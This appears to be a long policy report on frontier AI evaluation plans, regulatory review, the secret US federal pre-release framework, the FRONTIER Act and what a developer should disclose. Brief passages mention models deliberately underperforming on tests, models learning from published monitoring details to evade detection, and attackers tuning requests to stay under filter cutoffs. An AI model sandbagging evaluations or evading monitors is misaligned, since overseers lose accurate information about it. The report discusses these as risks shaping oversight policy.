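The Model Report takes a lot of work. Besides the test results and samples, Alder has to describe how it built the model, provide the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), list its security measures and attach any available reports by outside evaluators. The six-month update probably takes the most work, because Alder must base it on a full risk assessment. A company that changes its model every few weeks could always be preparing the next update.

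Besides exempting some models from the six-month update, the code reduces companies' work in other ways. Alder can refer to documents it has already filed and cover several models in one report if readers need to see them together. Smaller companies can give less detail.

The state filings are lighter. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins advises developers that programs built for California and New York should need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The firm sells compliance advice and has little reason to understate the work, which makes its judgment somewhat more credible.

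None of this is a strong objection to filing an evaluation plan that Alder has already written. The main extra work would be answering the regulator's questions.

### Who would read the plans

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff in July 2025 but said there were too few of them. They supported a safety unit of 100 people within a team of 200 for the whole AI Act. They warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it recruits directly from leading laboratories, pays technical staff unusually well for government and hires quickly.

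New York started later and on a smaller scale. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, little more than three months before the law was to take effect, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time employees would follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team.

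New York has also arranged for a new center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. More than 80 scientists will contribute. But the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so its scientists would see only the redacted version of Alder's framework. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

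New York and Illinois each charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering their laws, so funding for the responsible offices can grow with their work. California's SB 53 has no such charge.

Reviewing early filings might take between five and six full-time staff. This rough estimate assumes that ten developers each file four plans a year and that two specialists spend three weeks on each plan, for a total of 240 person-weeks, with each reviewer working 44 weeks a year. A safety unit of 100 could manage that workload, but it would have strained DIGIT in its first months. If 300 models a year needed review, which is possible if the EU never raises its computing threshold, the work would take about 41 reviewers at the same rate.

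The estimate depends heavily on how long each review takes, and nobody has much experience reviewing these plans. A regulator could also keep every plan on file but closely examine only a quarter of them, chosen at random. With 40 plans, this would take fewer than two full-time reviewers, and no developer could know in advance whether its plan would be examined.

### The case for filing before tests start

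The main benefit is time to fix a bad test. If an official notices in March that Alder's 60 graduates never attempt the hardest planning step, Alder can add a task in an afternoon. If the official notices in July, Alder has to recruit new graduates and repeat the study while customers are already using the model.

Early filing would also let a regulator compare companies before they had results to defend. Three developers might all promise to withhold a model that gives "substantial help" with biological weapons, but set their thresholds at 10, 15 and 25 points. The highest threshold may be reasonable if that company used easier tasks, but a regulator with all three plans could ask for an explanation. It might also notice that none of the companies planned to test for some serious risk, which no single company could discover from its own files.

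A third benefit is early warning. If Alder expects that Alder 3 may cross its biological threshold, health and security agencies could use the spring to prepare. The EU already gets some early warning from the forecasts of future risk tiers in companies' frameworks, but an evaluation plan would tie such a forecast to a particular model and month.

An official who lacks the right expertise could ask outside scientists to comment under a duty of confidentiality, much as Belfield proposed for assessments before training. This would especially help a small office, though the best-qualified scientists may already work for the developer or a competitor.

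### Leaks, delay and the appearance of approval

A regulator that collected plans from every leading developer would be an attractive target for thieves. One break-in could reveal which abilities each company expects its next model to have and how it intends to test them. The European code's promise of confidential treatment does not prevent such a break-in.

The three states also have no specific public-records exemption for evaluation plans. California's law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports, and New York and Illinois likewise exempt particular kinds of reports. If Alder voluntarily sent its March plan to California, the plan would be exempt only if a more general exemption, such as one for trade secrets, covered it. Any state that wants early plans should first extend its exemption to include them.

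Alder can also reduce what a thief would find. It could file its thresholds, pass marks and sample sizes but leave the tasks with an outside evaluator. Or it could send only the cryptographic hash and let an official read the plan at Alder's offices. A hash takes almost no space to store and no expertise to receive, so even a very small regulator could start with that.

How long filing delays testing depends on whether the rule requires permission or only notice. If Alder has to wait for permission, a slow regulator could hold up testing for weeks, and a company might respond by running informal tests first and filing the plan afterward. Requiring only notice avoids most of this, because Alder could file on Friday and start on Monday, and the regulator could send any comments later. The European code similarly allows some Model Reports to arrive after release.

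The appearance of approval is harder to prevent. Alder might tell customers that it had "filed its safety plan with the regulator", and many would assume that someone had checked it. An official who raised no objection in March may find it embarrassing to criticize the same test in July. Legislators could state that receiving a plan does not mean approving it, forbid companies from suggesting otherwise, and assign different staff to judge the results. These measures would help, but a company in court would still point out that the regulator had the plan for three months and did not object.

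On balance, these problems are reasons to keep the first version of early filing small. Filing a short, dated plan, with no waiting period, would prevent Alder from quietly changing its pass mark, even if no one read the plan right away. Full expert review should wait until an office has the staff to do it well, because a hurried review would catch few mistakes but look like approval.

### When a regulator can read but not act

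An expert who finds a serious flaw still needs a way to get it fixed. The European Commission can ultimately require a company to restrict or recall a model, but the state laws have no comparable clause for stopping a release because a test was weak. If Alder's framework permits the test and Alder describes it honestly, a California official could conclude that the test was nearly worthless and still have nothing to enforce.

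Some state politicians already think company disclosure is not enough. When Governor Kathy Hochul of New York launched the Binghamton testing program, she said the stakes were too high to take companies at their word. Spangler reports that New York might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which more transparency cannot guarantee.

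Defenders of disclosure can answer that a company may fix a weak test to avoid public criticism from customers, investors or researchers, and that its lawyers will check public statements carefully because all three states penalize materially false ones. Legislators who do not yet know which tests work may also be wise to collect evidence before giving officials a veto.

That answer works best for documents that outsiders can read. It is much weaker for a confidential plan, because customers and researchers cannot react to flaws they never see. A regulator that receives plans in secret therefore needs at least a modest power. It could have the right to send written objections that the company must answer before release, and to publish that an objection remains unresolved. Alder would still decide whether to release Alder 3, but its managers would know in June that the public would learn of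 any unresolved objection, even if the details of the test stayed secret.

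## US federal review before release and the secrecy of its rules

The US federal government asks developers for access to their models before release, which European and state regulators do not routinely receive. Federal officials test the models under rules that they finished in August 2026 and have shown only to selected companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the government plans to test a model, or whether it follows that plan.

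### The executive order of June 2

President Donald Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

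The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The company can also help choose "trusted partners", organizations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press reports usually describe the period as ending with public release.

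A rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days for review before release, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Alder could comply with the order without showing anyone its March plan, because the order is a request for models and does not mention evaluation plans. Officials might test Alder 3 without knowing that Alder's own limit is 12 successes in 100 simulated intrusions. They would share their assessment with Alder only "as appropriate". The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so they would not check Alder's study of biological planning.

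### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit later filed in a suit against the government, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used these powers to control access to an AI model.

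Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited group of trusted partners chosen by government agencies. The bureau lifted all its controls on the two models on June 30. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit its most advanced models to vetted partners. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a governance consultant describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

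These events make it harder to believe that the later framework is purely voluntary. De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. No published rule sets out what would happen to a company that declined to take part, but companies that saw Anthropic lose its public service in ninety minutes have reason to be careful. Anthropic's customers were also exposed, because a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning and with no published process for restoring access.

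### The framework that only some companies saw

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. The official acknowledged this, but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

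The White House went over the framework with invited companies the next day. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). People familiar with the meetings described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
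- Open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves, are exempt.
- During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the release version. That makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems before the planned release date. The exemption for open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

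### What could stay secret and what critics want published

Few critics want the government to publish everything. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) also accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. The table, based mainly on De Mooy's proposals, separates those details from what critics want to see.

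| Part of the review | Reasonable to withhold | What critics want published | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | Test tasks and detailed scores | The abilities that trigger review and the standard of evidence | The NSA director decides; press reports give a vague definition |
| How long it lasts | Technical reasons for a delay | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model | "Up to 30 days", with no public rule on extensions |
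| Who gets early access | Partners' security arrangements | The criteria for choosing partners | Roughly 100 organizations had access in early August |
| What it finds | Vulnerabilities and methods of attack | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to publish results |
| How to appeal | Classified evidence | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | The order creates no rights enforceable in court |

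Export controls offer a precedent. For decades, De Mooy notes, the government kept its assessment methods classified but published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules, so companies could look up their obligations.

The comparison with encryption only partly fits because hacking skill, unlike the length of an encryption key, has no agreed unit. A public threshold would have to describe that skill in words or use a substitute such as training compute, which De Mooy considers useful for screening but not as a definition of risk. Even an imprecise public description would let a developer argue that officials had misapplied it.

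The argument for secrecy is that publishing the review process would show attackers what the government checks and what it overlooks. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the administration's strongest available argument but says officials had not made it publicly. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House did defend keeping parts of the evaluation secret. Developers could also train a model to fail tests they had seen. Both concerns justify withholding the test tasks, but neither justifies hiding from companies how long a review can last or whom to ask for a second opinion.

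More than 25 organizations, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They argued that the government has a basic responsibility to share how it reviews frontier models, and that secrecy could entrench the largest developers. Those developers can prepare for the review, while smaller and open-source companies, which the White House had mostly left out of its briefings, have to guess what it involves.

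If the press accounts are right, the framework exempts open models and will probably not apply to many companies with less advanced systems, which weakens the competition argument. But a growing company still needs to know when the rules will apply to it. Cybersecurity firms outside the trusted-partner program may also lose business to competitors that can use the best models weeks earlier.

Londoño argues more narrowly that outside review is meant to let people trust a model without relying on its developer's word, so a review that nobody can inspect fails at its main purpose. Outsiders may suspect favoritism when the government approves a model, or a grudge when it restricts one. Londoño would have the White House publish its criteria and its definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" while withholding details that would help attackers. Congress or a court could then compare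 officials' decisions with the published criteria, although publication alone would not prove that officials applied them fairly.

A Semafor columnist is less troubled, arguing that nobody can yet certify that a model is safe and that the practical purpose of the review is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That could include abilities useful for the government's own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway. On this view, secrecy does little harm as long as nobody treats the review as a safety certificate. But De Mooy notes that the government could encourage participation by letting companies say that their models completed the 30-day review. Customers could easily mistake this for approval.

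### The lawsuit for the framework's text

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The group also asked for the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the program and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

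The group sued under FOIA on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington, claiming that the agencies failed to handle an urgent request quickly and failed to produce the records. It argues that ordinary timelines would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may bring another secret review. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

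In September the two sides reached an agreement and the group narrowed its request. On October 30, the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list that the government supplied:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
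| Draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages identifying trusted partners to AI companies, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's case looks strongest for the 28 messages. It says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. The dates show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so almost seven weeks afterward.

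The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and a White House official implied on August 3 that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken loosely, or someone may have classified the text later, but a judge could reasonably ask which happened. The 2015 law protects cybersecurity information that others share with the government, but officials wrote this framework themselves. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use the protection for internal deliberation to hide rules they have already adopted, although the protection for communications with the president is broader.

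FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government said it could not separate any part of the seven pages, which is a strong claim given that the executive order had already publicly listed their main subjects.

The group had also asked for records identifying the program's legal authority. The government pointed to the draft order from May, which describes discussions of authority between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers. If that is the only relevant record, the public has no final document explaining which law permits the review.

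In early November, the government had still not published the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Outsiders knew of the framework's contents mainly from the people who had described it to Axios in August.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on June 4, two days after the executive order. They later split the draft, and on July 23 Obernolte introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes who would produce each document and who would see it.

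| Document | Who must produce it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | The public |
| Transparency report, before or at release | All frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Yearly audit of compliance with the framework | Large developers, through an outside auditor | The public, with redactions; federal officials and participating state attorneys general |
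| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; participating state attorneys general |
| Reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Large developers | The same officials |
| Records for continuing outside assessment | Very large developers | A federally licensed assessor, without redactions |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines large developers mostly by their spending. Under the bill, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion but earned $100 million would qualify, although it would fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Very large developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.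 The Under Secretary could raise these limits and the computing threshold but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

Alder would still not have to file its March plan, but its assessor would have to file a plan with the Under Secretary before getting a license. The plan would describe the assessor's benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. An assessor would lose its license if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work. The plan would cover the assessor's general approach, so it might not fix the pass mark for Alder 3.

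The standard assessors must apply is much less precise. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could disagree widely about the benefits of a general-purpose model, and an optimistic one might accept a serious danger in exchange for them. This makes the standard harder to check than Alder's 15-point threshold.

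Developers could redact their transparency reports on the same grounds as under the state laws, and could also redact "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of a monitoring plan. The Under Secretary could limit redactions by setting standards for how developers justify them. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to write vague ones than they have under California's law.

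The bill is stricter than the state laws in other respects. Theft of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. In most cases the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic had much less protection than this in June. But the procedure would be exclusive only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration might still use export controls and give a different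 reason.

### Other federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a new Department of Energy program for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is the federal proposal closest to the review in the June order, but it would make participation mandatory and give the program a basis in law. The public would still learn little from the testing unless the department also published its criteria and results.

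Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Evaluators would not need a license, so the draft lacks the FRONTIER Act's main safeguard against weak assessors. The government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before a court reviewed the evidence. Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from a repeat of June, but it could delay action in an emergency. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

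### Which state laws would survive

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

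The administration then tried to pressure states through an executive order instead of a new statute. The December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

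For three years, the June discussion draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

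If courts read it that way, Alder would no longer have to send those states quarterly summaries of its internal use, and would report catastrophic risks to the Under Secretary instead. New York's AI office would probably also lose its power to require companies to submit their frameworks, and no state could try early filing of evaluation plans. The public would gain federal minimum standards and stronger assessors, but would depend on one official, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, to keep them strong.

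The bill may change considerably. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, and would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. A state could then still require Alder to file a dated evaluation plan before testing, provided courts treated the requirement as stricter than federal law.

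## Deciding what to publish

Alder has three main options. It can publish its full plan, publish a summary and leave the full text with a regulator, or show the plan only to outside auditors, who read it in confidence and publish their conclusions. The options differ in how many people can check the plan for mistakes and how much of it each of them can see.

### The case for full publication

In comments on a draft of the California report, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asked for enough scientific detail to let independent experts analyze, criticize and repeat a developer's tests. A label such as "medium risk" alone does not give them that detail. CDT argued that the science of testing AI is too young to assume that a company's tests are sound, even if the company ran them in good faith. When the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of mathematics problems,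 its results differed substantially from OpenAI's own.

Publishing a plan also lets more people check it for flaws. Suppose one of Alder's tests has a flaw that each specialist has a 5% chance of noticing. If three officials read the plan, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). With 50 outside specialists, the chance is about 92%. The real gain would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things, and fewer than 50 specialists may find time to read the plan.

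Outsiders can also hold a company to its public promises. CDT cites reporting that Google broke a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new models. Journalists could make that charge only because they knew of the commitment. CDT also expects developers to be more reluctant to skip an important test if they would have to admit it publicly.

The public also needs to be able to scrutinize regulators. If a regulator accepted a 10-point mark from one company and a 25-point mark from another, readers of both plans could ask why. If the plans were secret, nobody outside the agency would know about the difference. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments have limited resources, and that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. They conclude that policy should often prioritize public disclosure.

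### What publication can damage

A realistic test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons has to include the steps that novices find hard, and its answer key has to explain how to get them right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. Developers already withhold details of their scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

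Details of safeguards can help the people they are meant to stop, though some details help far more than others. In their paper on access for outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues describe several levels of detail. A company can list its types of safeguards and the kinds of incident it tracks. It can add figures on how accurately its filters classify requests. Or it can hand over the filters themselves, with their training data and the scores at which they block a request. An attacker would learn little from the list, but could use the exact scores to write requests that stay just below the cutoff. Models may also learn from published monitoring details how to avoid detection.

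Hiding a flaw without fixing it is a weak defense. Bommasani and colleagues note that computer security experts distrust "security through obscurity", and they recommend warning the companies that can repair a specific flaw before telling everyone else. Developers can also get outside scrutiny without making information public. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on internal use that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

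Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may train on its tasks. Brundage and colleagues suggest putting a distinctive marker in the test data so that evaluators can check whether a model has trained on that data. If it has, the developer still needs a new test.

The last worry is that most people cannot interpret the material. One reader might take an 11-point gain on biology tasks as proof that Alder 3 is dangerous, and another as proof that it is safe because the limit was 15. This is a better reason to explain the result than to withhold it. People who cannot interpret the material can still benefit when outside experts read it, just as patients who never read a drug trial's protocol benefit when other doctors can.

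The first three dangers come from disclosing a plan's tasks, answers, filter settings and any unrepaired flaws, so they give Alder no reason to hide its pass marks or sample sizes.

### Giving the full text to fewer readers

Supporters of publishing a summary and giving the regulator the full plan want someone with legal authority to see everything. An official who reads about a serious danger can warn other agencies, and a regulator with several companies' plans can compare them. Bommasani and colleagues think that companies risk little by sharing sensitive commercial information with a government that has good information security. The public then has to trust that the summary is fair and that officials have read the full plan, which an office with only a few staff may struggle to do.

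Brundage and colleagues argue for using auditors. They say public transparency alone cannot establish how far to trust a frontier developer, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Published material rarely gives precise test conditions or shows whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone will have enough technical skill and agility.

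The paper predicts that confidential information will matter more over time. Companies may keep some dangerous systems entirely in-house, where the public can't test them. As systems become more complex, their final answers will reveal less about how they reached them. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests.

A few well-informed readers can be more likely to catch a flaw than many readers who see less. Suppose Alder publishes its plan without the tasks, and each outside specialist now has only a 1% chance of noticing the flaw. Fifty specialists would have about a 39% chance of catching it. Two auditors with full access, each with a 40% chance, would have a 64% chance. These figures are invented, and others could reverse the result, but they show why the choice depends so much on what a company removes before it publishes.

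A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. At present, developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, seldom reveal the terms, and can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. If the public is told only that the auditor was satisfied, it has to trust an auditor the company chose.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

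*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It recommends a detailed report at least every quarter from evaluators who work inside the company. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether a redaction hid a minor security detail or the main result.

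### How much room there is for more disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that neither individual AI companies nor the industry has reached the Pareto frontier, the point where gaining more of one good means losing some of another. They argue that disclosure practices are so immature that companies could publish much more while giving up little or nothing else. Arguments about publication usually assume instead that each new disclosure requires giving up some security or commercial advantage.

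Existing safety frameworks suggest that companies could publish more. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had a median of 18%, and the lowest, Cohere's, scored 8%. But a company that matched the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would score 54%. For governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. A company would struggle to argue that publishing such commitments is dangerous when its competitors already publish them, though it might reasonably argue that it cannot yet keep them.

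*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point, that ranged from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. The average score was 41 out of 100. The table gives the share of points that some of the companies earned on the topics closest to evaluation and monitoring plans.

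| Company | Risks and risk tests | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Amazon | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 32% | 37% | 43% |

Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. IBM was the only company to publish the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the risk tests. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and seven published the levels of risk at which they would act.

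The index scores monitoring generously. A company gets credit for steps such as running a bug bounty or having a way to report misuse, so it could earn full marks without saying how many conversations it reviews or what would set off an alarm. The scores are also dated, since they cover each company's main model as of May 2025, before the California law and the EU's rules for these models took effect. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and the researchers made others stricter, so it is hard to say how much disclosure actually declined.

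IBM's overall score of 95 is weak evidence for the California argument. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a developer of far more capable models has more information that it can justify withholding. The security figures are more persuasive. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think a company can give that much detail with little or no loss of protection.

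These sources overlap, since Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, leads the index and helped write the EU code. Still, their main point is easy to check against Alder's plan. Alder could publish its 15-point mark without helping a competitor or an attacker, but publishing its biology tasks might help one. The argument from immature practice therefore settles whether to publish the mark, but not whether to publish the tasks.

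### Whether publication changes conduct

Companies can publish a great deal and change nothing, which critics call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues describe an early example from tobacco. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required packs to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, while their own research confirmed the harm. CDT adds that token disclosure uses up political attention needed for better rules.

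Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure more carefully in other fields. A 1996 US law requires water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that among larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, the rule cut total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. Suppliers test their own water, so changes in testing or reporting could explain part of the fall.

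The evidence from restaurants is less encouraging. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, attributed a fall of about 20% in hospital admissions for foodborne illness to the grades. That finding did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and illness then followed the same pattern in parts of the region that had no grades.

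Neither case is much like AI, where the worst harms are rare and a bad test may have no consequences for years. But the format of the water reports is worth copying. They print the measured level of a contaminant beside the legal limit, so customers can spot a violation without knowing any chemistry. Alder could print "limit: 15 points; result: 11 points". Because Alder sets its own limit, though, specialists still need enough detail to judge whether 15 was sensible.

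### Sorting eight lines of a plan

Alder can choose different options for different parts of the document. The table sorts eight lines from its plan by who should read each line first, and gives the date when the public should see it.

| Line in the plan | First reader | Public release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-point gap between the two groups of graduates counts as crossing the biological threshold. | Public | March | This is a promise, and it is no use to an attacker. |
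| Alder 3 reaches the cyber threshold if it completes 13 or more of 100 intrusion tasks. | Public | March | Readers can check the result against the mark and compare it with other companies' marks. |
| The biology planning tasks and their marking guide | Auditor | None planned | The answers could help someone prepare an attack. |
| The 100 intrusion tasks | Auditor | When Alder retires them, except any that reveal an unrepaired flaw | Early release would spoil the test. Later release lets researchers judge whether it was any good. |
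| Reviewers will read 300,000 random conversations, and Alder will report what share of simulated cases they catch. | Public | June, with the model | Readers need both figures to interpret a report of no misuse. |
| The scores at which the filter flags a conversation | Auditor | None while the filter is in use | Users could adjust their requests to stay below the cutoff. |
| One known attack still gets past the filter, and Alder will repair it by May 15. | Regulator | After the repair | Other companies' models may have the same flaw, and officials can warn them. |
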